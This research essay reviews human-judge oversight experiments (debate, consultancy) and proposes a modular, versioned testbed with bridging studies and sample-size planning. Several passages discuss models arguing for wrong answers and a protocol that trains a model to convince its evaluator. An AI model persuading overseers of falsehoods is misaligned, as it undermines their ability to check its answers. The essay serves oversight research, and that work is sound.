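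| Michael and colleagues | Inherited (QuALITY) | Debate adapted, consultancy new | New, released | Released | New |
| Khan and colleagues | Inherited (QuALITY) | Inherited, changed | Code released | – | New |
| Kenton and colleagues | Inherited (QuALITY and eight others) | Inherited, extended | No human interface needed | – | None, AI judges |
| *Confirmation bias* | New | Inherited, changed | New | Inherited from 2022 for a reanalysis | New |
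| Rahman and colleagues | New | Inherited | – | – | New |
| Carro and colleagues | New | Inherited, changed | Code released | Data released | New |

As expected, every team that used human judges recruited its own participants, and nearly every team took its protocol rules from someone else. Task sets match the expectation less closely than they appear to in the table.

### Questions that stayed close to home

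Six of the nine papers use QuALITY, but Samuel Bowman, who helped create it, co-authored five of those six. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, are the only team in the table that used it without him. Much of the apparent reuse is therefore one network of researchers reusing its own material. The three most recent teams all worked with new questions.

For the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on various subjects and kept four in which it was right about 75 percent of the time. They adapted legal questions from a bar exam prep book and medical questions from a surgery textbook. For Lojban, they took grammatical sentences from a random generator, scrambled the words to make the wrong options, and checked both with a parser. Another group could reuse these questions, but with a different model, the accuracy would no longer be about 75 percent.

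The most extensive reuse in the table was by a team building on its own earlier work. Parrish and colleagues kept the stories, questions and opening arguments from their study of six months earlier for their two-turn debates, and paid new writers only for rebuttals. This let them study what the rebuttals added to arguments they had already tested. They still replaced the judges and changed the judging page.

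Reuse can also improve a task set. Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to give MMLU questions to people, and they found recurring formatting errors during their pilots. MMLU's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones, and Bowman and colleagues used the corrected version of 30 August 2022 in their experiment. A later group that reports using MMLU without giving the version may therefore have used slightly different questions.

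### Rules that changed on the way

Consultancy is the part that other groups have reused most widely. Carro and colleagues trace it from Michael and colleagues, through Khan, Kenton, Rahman and their colleagues, to their own experiment. The core rule, that an expert has an assigned answer, has stayed the same, but other rules have changed. For example, Michael and colleagues let the judge choose when to stop, while Carro and colleagues fixed the number of rounds.

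Debates also differ in turn order. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the two sides wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. Kenton and colleagues ran sequential debates, in which the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying in the same round. Carro and colleagues had both sides write simultaneously in every round, because earlier work had found that judges may favour whoever speaks second. Debate scores from two studies could therefore differ because of turn order alone.

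The meaning of "open consultancy", in which the model picks its own side, has shifted further. Fabien Roger introduced the term in 2024 for a protocol that also trains the model to convince its evaluator. Kenton and colleagues dropped the training requirement, and Recchia and colleagues followed them. Recchia and colleagues agree with Roger that a trained consultant would be harder to beat. But their participants did not benefit from extra help even against the weaker, untrained version, so the change does not undermine their negative result. It would matter a great deal if a team reported success, because the same protocol might fail against a trained consultant.

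Other groups have also reused participant instructions, sometimes almost word for word. Bowman and colleagues warned participants that the assistant was very reluctant to contradict itself, so they should reset the conversation from time to time. Recchia and colleagues gave the same warning about GPT-3.5, a different company's model. The warning may have been true of both models, but a group that copies such advice should check that it holds for its own model.

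Recchia and colleagues reused only the idea of the 2022 interface, not the interface itself. Their page had a similar reset button, but it also had a button that sent the original question straight to the model. Participants in 2022 had to decide how to phrase the question, so the new button made it easier to ask for an answer and accept it. Comparisons of the two experiments need to account for this difference as well as the new model, questions and participants.

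### A record that outlasted its testbed

Outsiders could never run the 2022 experiment in its original form because they had neither the assistant nor the web page, but its transcripts were easier to preserve. About three years later, Bowman gave Recchia and colleagues access to the transcripts, and they could analyse 399 of the 400 assisted conversations about MMLU and 398 of the 400 about QuALITY. They examined whether people had evaluated the model's answers or had mostly deferred to it when unsure, which the published averages could not show.

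This analysis needed little more than the number of messages and resets in each conversation and whether the final answer was right, none of which requires a working model. But a transcript can't show what the assistant would have replied to a different question, so saved records are poor for testing a new protocol. They are best for questions about what people did, though the researchers could not go back and ask participants what they had known beforehand.

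Bowman's team also gave outside researchers data from a replication of the experiment. The outsiders could study either run only because the team shared its records.

Transcripts can also serve as examples for models. Both Parrish and colleagues and Michael and colleagues released their data partly for training. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 one conversation from each of their 192 participants and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. Its normal score was 75 percent, and the researchers had promised a bonus to anyone whose conversations raised it by ten points. Nobody earned the bonus, but one participant raised the score to 84.9 percent. The researchers suspect that this person's long exchanges simply gave the model more opportunity to reconsider. Luck may also have contributed, since this was the best of 192 attempts.

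### What stands in the way of a full rerun

Released code removes only some of the work of reusing a testbed. Michael and colleagues link to a version of their platform labelled as the one from the 2023 experiments, so others can see exactly what the team ran. But a group that wants to repeat the AI debates will have to connect another model once OpenAI withdraws GPT-4. There is no sign that any later team in the table used the platform, even though it was the most complete one available.

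Carro and colleagues released code and data for all their experiments. Most of the models they used are commercial, and the three that anyone can download and keep are small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

Rebuilding an interface from a paper is risky because small features can affect the result. On Michael and colleagues' platform, the judge saw a round's speeches only after both debaters had submitted them. The dishonest debater often took longer to write, so a judge who watched the speeches arrive could have guessed from the timing who was lying. A programmer working only from the rules about turns and character limits could easily leave out this delay. The platform also listed quotations in the order they appeared in the story and showed judges the score they would get if either answer turned out to be right.

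Recruitment is harder to copy than software. Parrish and colleagues moved from Mechanical Turk to the freelancing site Upwork because they wanted judges to finish whole batches of work, which meant building each judge a personal page of assigned tasks. They received 144 applications, rated 56 as strong, and chose the people with the most relevant experience, such as teaching or law, for their pilot. Another team could follow these steps and still recruit a different sort of judge. Recchia and colleagues relied partly on personal judgment, which another team can't copy. They chose freelancers who had completed a small version of the task and whom a project manager or the lead researcher considered prompt, committed and cooperative.

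A few judges can make a large difference to a score. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged. Without those debates, accuracy falls from 84 to about 79 percent. The same two people may also have raised the consultancy score, so the drop does not show how much of debate's lead came from them. But a rerun with equally careful but slightly less gifted judges could get a noticeably lower score even if nothing else changed.

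Hiring a new group is also expensive. Base pay for the 106 people in the main comparison of *Confirmation bias* came to about $90,000, not counting bonuses or the researchers' time.

Printed instructions leave out some of what participants know. Bowman and colleagues printed their instructions for QuALITY, but for MMLU they noted only that they had used a slight variant. They also exchanged questions and comments with their participants, amounting to several pages from each. The later instructions in *Confirmation bias* are unusually complete, but they refer participants to a training video that the printed text can't replace. Even detailed reports can leave basic facts unclear. According to the main text of Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study, the team invited ten writers to take part, but according to the appendix, it hired twelve.

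Groups also develop their own customs. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. This custom developed over months among people who both debated and judged. A new group given the same instructions might be more forgiving at first, which would help dishonest debaters.

There is much less evidence that ethics approval or consent terms prevent reuse, and no case has come to light among these studies. Bowman and colleagues warned participants that everything they typed might eventually be published, which left the team free to share it. The clearest example of withheld material comes from Parrish and colleagues, who released their writers' arguments except those about stories in QuALITY's test set, because QuALITY's creators keep that set private. Consent probably matters more for material such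 as the screen recordings in *Confirmation bias*, since a recording of someone's browser can easily include private information.

Lack of credit for maintenance is also a plausible obstacle, though there is no direct evidence for it here. Michael and colleagues attribute some of the uneven timing of their conditions to limited engineering capacity. Bowman and colleagues credited the person who built their interface and made everyone who worked on the unpublished models and infrastructure a co-author. This kind of credit rewards people for building a system but gives no one a reason to keep it running three years later.

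### What happened when researchers tried to repeat human evaluations

Nobody has systematically tried to repeat oversight experiments, but the ReproHum project has tried to repeat human evaluations from across language research, such as studies in which people rate a program's summaries. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five years of such evaluations and estimated that another team could repeat only about 5 percent of them from public information, or about 20 percent with help from the original researchers.

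The project also looked for experiments that several laboratories could repeat together. According to *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), only 13 percent of the papers the team considered were practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. Details of the experiments were missing, and some of the original researchers did not reply. All but one of the experiments the team selected had flaws that made an exact repetition questionable, so it decided instead to standardise each experiment and then have it repeated twice.

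In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) reported flaws in every experiment they had selected. In some, the software had loaded the wrong outputs for people to rate. In others, researchers had excluded participants without a rule set in advance, or the published numbers did not match the data.

These percentages don't transfer directly to oversight research. Several papers in the table print far more of their instructions than a typical evaluation of summaries, but their experiments also have more parts that can go missing. The jump from 5 to 20 percent is probably the most useful result for this field, because it shows how much depends on reaching the original researchers while they still have the files and remember what they did. The 2022 transcripts became useful to outsiders in this way.

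### The case for separate designs

Reuse is not always desirable, because a new question may need a design that the old testbed can't provide. Judges in Michael and colleagues' debates began with almost no opinion about the story, so the experiment could not show whether debate works on people who already believe something false. To study that, Rahman and colleagues needed people with real views about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues borrowed the idea of comparing judges who start with true and false beliefs, but had each person judge only one debate so that nothing learned in one could affect the next.

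Separate designs also protect against flaws in a task set that would affect everyone who uses it. In QuALITY, some answers marked as correct appear to be ambiguous or wrong, which matters for debate. Michael and colleagues asked debaters who had read the story whether the marked answer was correct. The debaters rated it as ambiguous 10 percent of the time and wrong 3 percent of the time, even though the team had chosen only questions on which QuALITY's own careful readers agreed. The researchers therefore estimated that the highest score a judge could expect was about 92.5 percent.

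The researchers had also asked judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked, so judges partly had to guess what the writer had in mind. Parrish and colleagues had noticed a related problem with questions about things like a story's mood, where both answers could be defended and one was merely better. If all the evidence for debate came from QuALITY, it would be hard to tell whether debate helps in general or only with such questions.

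The later studies make that explanation less likely. Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed health claims better with debate than with consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose among people who read a debate but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a consultant. These teams used different questions, different people and no hidden story, so their agreement with the QuALITY results is better evidence that debate helps people than repeating the experiment on the same stories would be. However, all of the studies still use consultancy as the comparison.

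This independence makes conflicting results hard to explain. Parrish and colleagues and Michael and colleagues reached different results, but their designs differed in several ways, so any explanation is partly a guess. A rerun that changed only one thing could have settled the question. Researchers have produced many new designs since 2022, but outside groups have done hardly any reruns of that kind.

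## A design with replaceable parts and numbered versions

Outside groups have hardly ever rerun an oversight experiment with a single change, partly because teams usually build the questions, prompts, web page and recruitment together for one paper. A team could instead build the testbed from parts that others can replace one at a time, and number each combination of parts. Many features of the design proposed below are already used in automated tests of AI models or in social science, but no published oversight experiment seems to have combined them.

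### Seven modules

Each module has fixed inputs and outputs, so a group can replace it without rewriting the others.

| Module | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | A version number and a question number | The question and options, any text meant only for debaters, and, for scoring alone, the answer key and expert reference |
| Model connection | The conversation so far, the prompt and the settings | The reply, the exact model version, the response time and a request number |
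| Protocol engine | The latest message or decision | Who acts next, what each side may see, and whether the exchange is over |
| Interface | Whatever the protocol engine releases to the judge | The judge's messages, clicks, answer and confidence, with times |
| Participant procedure | Entry requirements, pay and a list of conditions | An anonymous code, a condition, a question order, background answers and any withdrawal |
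| Scoring | The judge's answer and the answer key | Accuracy, the share of wrong answers caught, and the share of right answers rejected |
| Transcript log | Every message, event and setting from the other modules | One file per session that others can read and rescore |

Sudhir and colleagues have already built a protocol engine of this kind for simulated judges. Their Python package lets a researcher write a new protocol as a short piece of code and run it with any debater, judge and set of questions with known answers. A debater is a function that takes the conversation and an assigned answer and returns an argument. An engine for human judges would also need a web page, time limits and a rule for what happens when someone leaves halfway.

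The answer key should go only to the scoring module, so that neither the model nor the judge's browser can receive it by accident. If participants see the right answer after each question, as they did in 2022, the scoring module releases it once they have answered. Rules about who sees what and when belong in the protocol engine rather than the web page. On Michael and colleagues' platform, for example, there was a delay before the judge saw each round's speeches. If that delay were a written rule of the protocol, replacing the web page would not remove it.

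The task set has to contain the complete instructions. Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing AI models, has a mode in which a person attempts the same task as a model. According to *Human Agent*, a page of UK AISI's documentation, this mode works only if the task text contains everything the person needs to know. Many existing tasks don't meet this condition because some of their instructions are in the code that prompts the model. In an oversight testbed, the same fault would give the model information that participants lack, so comparing their scores would be unfair.

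### Software that could supply the modules

Inspect could supply the task set, model connection, scoring and transcript log. UK AISI advertises more than 200 ready-made evaluations for it. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* shows that a researcher can import one of these evaluations and replace the part that produces answers or the part that scores them.

Inspect's log suits an experiment that others will reanalyse. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, when someone corrects a score, the log keeps the old one along with the person's name and reason. For most of the large providers, it also stores an ID for each request, which would help a team that suspects an unannounced change to a model. By default, the log keeps the exact request sent to the provider only for the first few calls and for errors, so an oversight team should turn on complete logging. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the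 log can also show who changed a setting during a run, when and why.

Inspect's human mode records a person working alone in a Linux environment. It does not support conversation, and it offers no way to recruit people, assign them to conditions or let them question a model in a browser.

*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's open-source platform, on which researchers can assemble an experiment from ready-made stages, such as a survey, a live chat and a payout, without programming. People and AI models can take part in the same chat. The platform works with Prolific and exports the experiment's configuration, chat transcripts and survey answers in one archive.

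Researchers can also copy an existing experiment and change it. In the first 12 months of public access, which began in October 2024, 160 of the 597 new experiments started as copies. This suggests that shared software encourages reuse, although some researchers may have been copying their own drafts. Of the 222 experiments from the last six months, 74 percent had no participants, so most were probably trials.

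An oversight team would have to be careful with some of Deliberate Lab's features and limitations. Researchers can change a model's prompt during a session or enter an answer on a participant's behalf. The platform can also slow a model's replies to human typing speed, which would use up a judge's time if that time were limited. It supports only text, and participants cannot follow different paths depending on their earlier answers. The public version deletes experiment data after six months, so a team has to export its records before then. A debate with verified quotations would probably need a custom stage. An economics student built a custom stage for a bargaining game, so building one for debate seems feasible for a team with some programming skill.

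Empirica and oTree are older platforms for live experiments with several people. Researchers adapt Empirica by editing templates in JavaScript, a web programming language, and participants need only a browser. *Empirica* (2020) counts at least 31 experiments by more than 18 research teams. Economists and psychologists use oTree widely for strategic games. Both could supply the interface and part of the participant procedure, but Qian and colleagues say that they require substantial programming and were not designed with AI participants in mind. Qian and colleagues built a rival platform, however, and a group that already knows Empirica or oTree may find it easier to connect a model to it than to learn a new system.

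The proposed design uses Deliberate Lab for the interface and participants, Inspect for the questions, scoring and log, and a small protocol engine between them. Both tools can call a model. If the model-alone score comes from Inspect and the live chat runs through Deliberate Lab, the prompts or settings may differ, and the deference baseline would then be based on a slightly different model from the one participants used. All calls should therefore go through one model connection.

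### What each run has to record

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments that measure how AI affects what people can do. It recommends that researchers keep the exact model version fixed and measure participants' experience with AI and skill at the task before assigning them to conditions. It also recommends giving both groups the same screen, with the AI features switched off for the group without AI, and monitoring whether that group actually works without it.

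Most of this applies directly to oversight experiments. The advice about screens also matters when both groups have AI, because a debate page that is clearer than the chat page could make debate look like the better protocol. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for tests of potentially dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models. The checklist covers the number and type of questions, the quality checks on the grading criteria, the exact model version, the prompting methods and the number of runs. If there is a human comparison, it also covers how the researchers recruited the participants. Apart from an appendix with preliminary guidance on human studies, *STREAM (ChemBio)* deals with automated benchmarks, so it has no checklist entry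 for the screen or for the exchange between judge and model.

McCaslin and colleagues describe a benchmark change that is easy to miss. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included results on ProtocolQA, a FutureHouse benchmark, but OpenAI had converted the multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones to make them harder. This may have improved the test, but the scores come from a different test than earlier scores reported under the same name.

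The proposed version record takes its entries from both documents and lists the changes since the previous version. Inspect already records the task version and its own software versions in each log. The following example is for an invented study in which people without a biology degree answer biology questions with a model's help.

| Entry | Version 1.3.0 |
|---|---|
| Dates | 2 to 27 March 2026 |
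| Changed since 1.2.0 | AI model only, with 1.2.0 rerun in the same weeks as a bridge |
| Task set | Biology questions, version 1, 400 items, key last checked in February 2026 |
| Model connection | Model B, dated version of 14 January 2026, prompt version 5, no web search |
| Protocol engine | Free conversation for up to five minutes, after which the person decides |
| Interface | Web page, release 3.1, with reset button and confidence scale |
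| Participant procedure | 180 British adults from Prolific, ten questions each, 20 dollars an hour, random assignment, AI experience measured first |
| Scoring | One point for each match with the key, release 2.0 |
| Transcript log | All sessions, with consent to share the text but not the background answers |
| Checks before the run | Unaided people 45 percent, model alone 78, experts 88, headroom 10 points |
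| Departures from the plan | Four withdrawals, and six sessions repeated after a service failure |

### Which changes break comparability

Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, already has version rules, described in its *Task Versioning*. Each task has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change, such as a new prompt, a bug fix or different questions, could affect scores. The letter advances when a change could break other people's software that runs the task. The maintainers list each new version in a public change log.

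Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates the purpose of version numbers with MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. In February 2026, a new version raised the time limit for each task to six minutes. In the guide's illustrative figures, GPT-4o scores 90.9 percent on the old version and GPT-5 scores 95.5 percent on the new one, a difference of 4.6 points. The difference is only 3.5 points when both models take the new version and 3.1 when both take the old one, so some of the apparent progress may come from the extra time. The standard errors are four to seven points, so even in real data these differences would be too small to support firm conclusions.

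With an automated test, a researcher can rerun the old model on the new version or install the old version for the new model, as Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains. A human testbed would need new participants for either. Its versioning rules also have to cover more, because a change that doesn't affect a program can still affect a person. The proposed scheme uses three numbers.

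| Kind of change | Examples | What the team does | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results stay comparable | Moving the page to another server, adding an entry to the log, correcting the scoring code and rescoring all stored answers | Describes the change | 1.3.0 becomes 1.3.1 |
| Results may shift | A new model, model version or prompt; new questions of the same kind; a new button, time limit, tutorial, rate of pay or recruitment platform | Runs a bridging study | 1.3.1 becomes 1.4.0 |
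| The testbed measures something else | Model judges instead of people, a difference in ability instead of a hidden text, finding an error instead of choosing an answer | Starts a new testbed and does not compare scores | 1.4.0 becomes 2.0.0 |

Correcting the answer key raises the comparability number in Inspect Evals. In this design it can count as a minor change, because the team can rescore every stored answer with the corrected key. This works only if participants never saw the old key. If the page marked a right answer as wrong, participants may have trusted the model less afterwards, and rescoring cannot undo that.

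Adding a protocol as an extra condition does not change the existing ones. The team should still run at least one old condition alongside it, since scores from last year's participants are a poor comparison. A team can test several changes in one bridging study if nobody needs to know their separate effects. For example, a team that replaces its tutorial and its confidence scale together would learn only their combined effect, which is often enough.

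### Checks before each run

A testbed can stop measuring oversight even if none of its parts change, for instance because participants have started using a chatbot in another window. The team should therefore repeat a few proposed checks before each run.

The team first has people from the current pool answer some of the questions without the assistant. Two hundred judgments are enough to estimate their accuracy to within about seven percentage points. If accuracy has risen unexpectedly since the last version, participants may be secretly using AI, or the sample may be more able. The team then runs the model on every question, using the best prompting method it can find, and calculates the headroom.

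Specialists also recheck the answer key for every question the model missed and for an equal number it got right. They should not know which are which, since that could influence their answers. Rechecking only the misses would find many of the key's errors, but not those where the model made the same mistake.

The last check is for ways to score well without the intended skill. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) uses the term protocol validity for the requirement that a score can't be earned without that skill. It examined 2,385 recorded attempts at 15 benchmarks for AI agents and found some that relied on shortcuts. In paired comparisons, the shortcuts raised scores by 0.45 to 1.00, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper recommends that each release and revision of a benchmark include evidence of validity. In an oversight testbed, the obvious shortcut is deference, so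 a team should compare participants' scores with those of the deference baseline and other simple rules, such as always choosing the longer argument. If one of these rules does as well as a careful participant, the score is not evidence of oversight.

Before the run, the team should also publish a rule for retiring task sets, so that it cannot drop one because the results are unwelcome. The proposed rule is to retire a set for a given model when the headroom is less than two and a half times the smallest gain the study could detect. The factor comes from the 2022 experiment, in which people recovered about two fifths of the headroom. At that rate, a five-point gain requires 12.5 points of headroom. The team should also retire a set if specialists disagree about the answers to more than a fifth of the questions the model misses. Both thresholds are judgment calls, and other teams may reasonably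 choose different ones.

In the invented study, Model B leaves 10 points of headroom, so the biology questions are due to be retired for that model. The team should still keep them, because weaker models may have enough headroom and the team will need the questions for the next bridging study.

### A worked bridging study

Suppose the team wants to replace both the model and the questions. If it changes both at once, it cannot tell which change affected the scores, so it also runs the new model on the old questions. The figures in this example are invented percentages of correct answers.

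| Version | Model | Questions | Model alone | People with the model | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.0, rerun | Old | Old | 62 | 70 | 8 |
| 1.3.0 | New | Old | 78 | 80 | 2 |
| 1.4.0 | New | New | 60 | 71 | 11 |

The new model raises people's accuracy by 10 points on the old questions, and the new questions then lower it by 9. A team that ran only versions 1.2.0 and 1.4.0 would see a one-point gain and might conclude that little had changed.

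The team might also have concluded that people had become slightly better at overseeing models, because their gain over the model rose from 8 to 11 points. But the gain fell to 2 points in the middle run, when only the model changed, and recovered on harder questions. With the equivalent of 1,250 independent judgments per run, the 10-point rise would be uncertain by about 3.4 points either way. With 290, it would be uncertain by about 7 points, so the team could not be confident that the gain had fallen at all.

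The runs with the old and the new model have to take place in the same weeks, with people whom the team assigns at random from one pool. Suppose the team had run version 1.2.0 a year earlier, when people scored 66 percent, and the developer had since withdrawn the old model. The team could then compare only that 66 percent with the 80 percent for the new model. The 14-point difference is the sum of two unknown numbers:

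80 − 66 = effect of the model + effect of the change in people

The 14-point gain could be 10 points from the new model and 4 from more practised participants, but it could also be 14 and 0, or 4 and 10. If the old model is no longer available, recruiting more people won't help, because they can't be tested with it. If it is still available and today's participants score 70 percent with it, the new model's effect is clearly 10 points. The other 4 come from whatever else has changed since the first run, such as the participants or a silent update to the old model.

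A team should therefore run the bridge as soon as it decides to adopt a new model, rather than wait for a shutdown notice. For the GPT-4 debates of 2023, it is almost certainly too late to recruit anyone because the model's shutdown is so close. The team can do the run with the new questions later, provided it repeats part of the run with the new model and old questions at the same time. It can test the software for all three runs beforehand with simulated judges.

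An open-weight model would give some protection against a missed bridge. In every run, the team could assign a small group to the same stored model and old questions. Because the model's files stay fixed, any change in that group's accuracy would have to come from chance, the participants or another part of the testbed. The stored model will eventually be far weaker than the others, but the team would use it only to detect changes in participants.

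### How many judgments a bridge needs

The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent judgments each condition needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value z₁ depends on the false-alarm risk the team accepts, and z₂ on its chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5 percent risk and an 80 percent chance, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With accuracies of 70 and 75 percent, n is 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

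| Rise in accuracy | Judgments per condition, 5 percent risk of a false alarm | Judgments per condition, 0.5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 75 percent | 1,250 | 2,120 |
| 70 to 80 percent | 290 | 490 |

The second column of judgments uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. The guidelines relax it for direct replications and for very large preregistered studies. Where a field has no established effect sizes, they suggest planning for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4 and call this conservative. An effect of 0.3 is a rise of about 13 points from a baseline of 70 percent, which seems too optimistic for oversight. By the same formula, the smallest difference that the 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies collected by Michael and colleagues could reliably detect is about 15 points.

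Judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people are consistently better than others. If each person makes m judgments and the correlation between them is r, the team has to multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1)r

If each participant answers ten questions and the correlation is 0.05, which corresponds to a spread of about ten points in people's true accuracy, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 1.45, from 1,250 to about 1,800. That is why the invented study has 180 participants. A comparison of two task sets also needs many questions in each, because otherwise a few unusually hard ones could account for the difference.

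Three runs of this size require 5,400 judgments. At five minutes each and 20 dollars an hour, wages come to about 9,000 dollars. At half an hour each, wages come to 54,000 dollars, not including tutorials, specialists or recruitment fees. A team that cares only about large shifts can plan to detect a ten-point change for less than a quarter of the cost.

### When parts affect each other

Critics could object that the parts of a testbed are not really separable. For example, the effect of a time limit or a reset button depends on the model. Replacing one part can therefore change the effect of another, even if every part keeps the same inputs and outputs.

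The bridging example can show this if the team adds a fourth run, with the old model on the new questions. Suppose people score 55 percent in that run. The new model then improves accuracy by 16 points on the new questions but only 10 on the old ones, so the model has no single effect. The order of the changes also matters, because the new questions lower accuracy by 15 points with the old model and by 9 with the new one.

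Measuring such an interaction takes about four times the sample of a simple comparison, according to the guidelines for randomised trials. Four groups contribute twice as much random error as two, so each group has to be twice as large, and there are twice as many groups. Finding a five-point interaction would take about 10,000 independent judgments in total, compared with 2,500 for a five-point difference between two conditions. Few teams could collect that many judgments for every pair of parts.

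The objection is correct, so a bridging study's result applies only to one change in one combination of parts, and the version record should include this limit. Parts that are likely to affect each other, such as a model, its prompt and the time limit, are better replaced and tested together. But the same interactions occur when a group rebuilds the whole testbed, and they are even harder to find then because everything has changed at once.

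### Whether upkeep is worth the cost

Shared software also needs people to maintain it. Inspect Evals has a nonprofit organisation to do this, even though it has no human participants. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the project now accepts code only from pre-approved contributors, while others can report problems and upload their logs. An oversight testbed would have fewer tasks, but its maintainers would also have to keep up with changes to web browsers, recruitment platforms and model services.

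Rebuilding may well take less time for a single group. A psychology student interviewed by Qian and colleagues estimated that building an election experiment without Deliberate Lab would have taken at least two to three months. If rebuilding an oversight testbed takes two and a half months of work and adapting a shared one takes half a month, sharing saves two months per study. If maintaining the shared testbed takes four months a year, it starts to save time overall only with the third study in a year. Human experiments take so long that a single group is unlikely to run three a year, but several groups together might.

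A team without funding for maintenance can still save the parts that need little of it. The questions, answer key, instructions, protocol rules, version record and transcripts are ordinary files that stay useful without the original model or interface, as the 2022 transcripts did. A group that expects to run only one study should probably use whatever interface is quickest to build and spend the time saved on these files.
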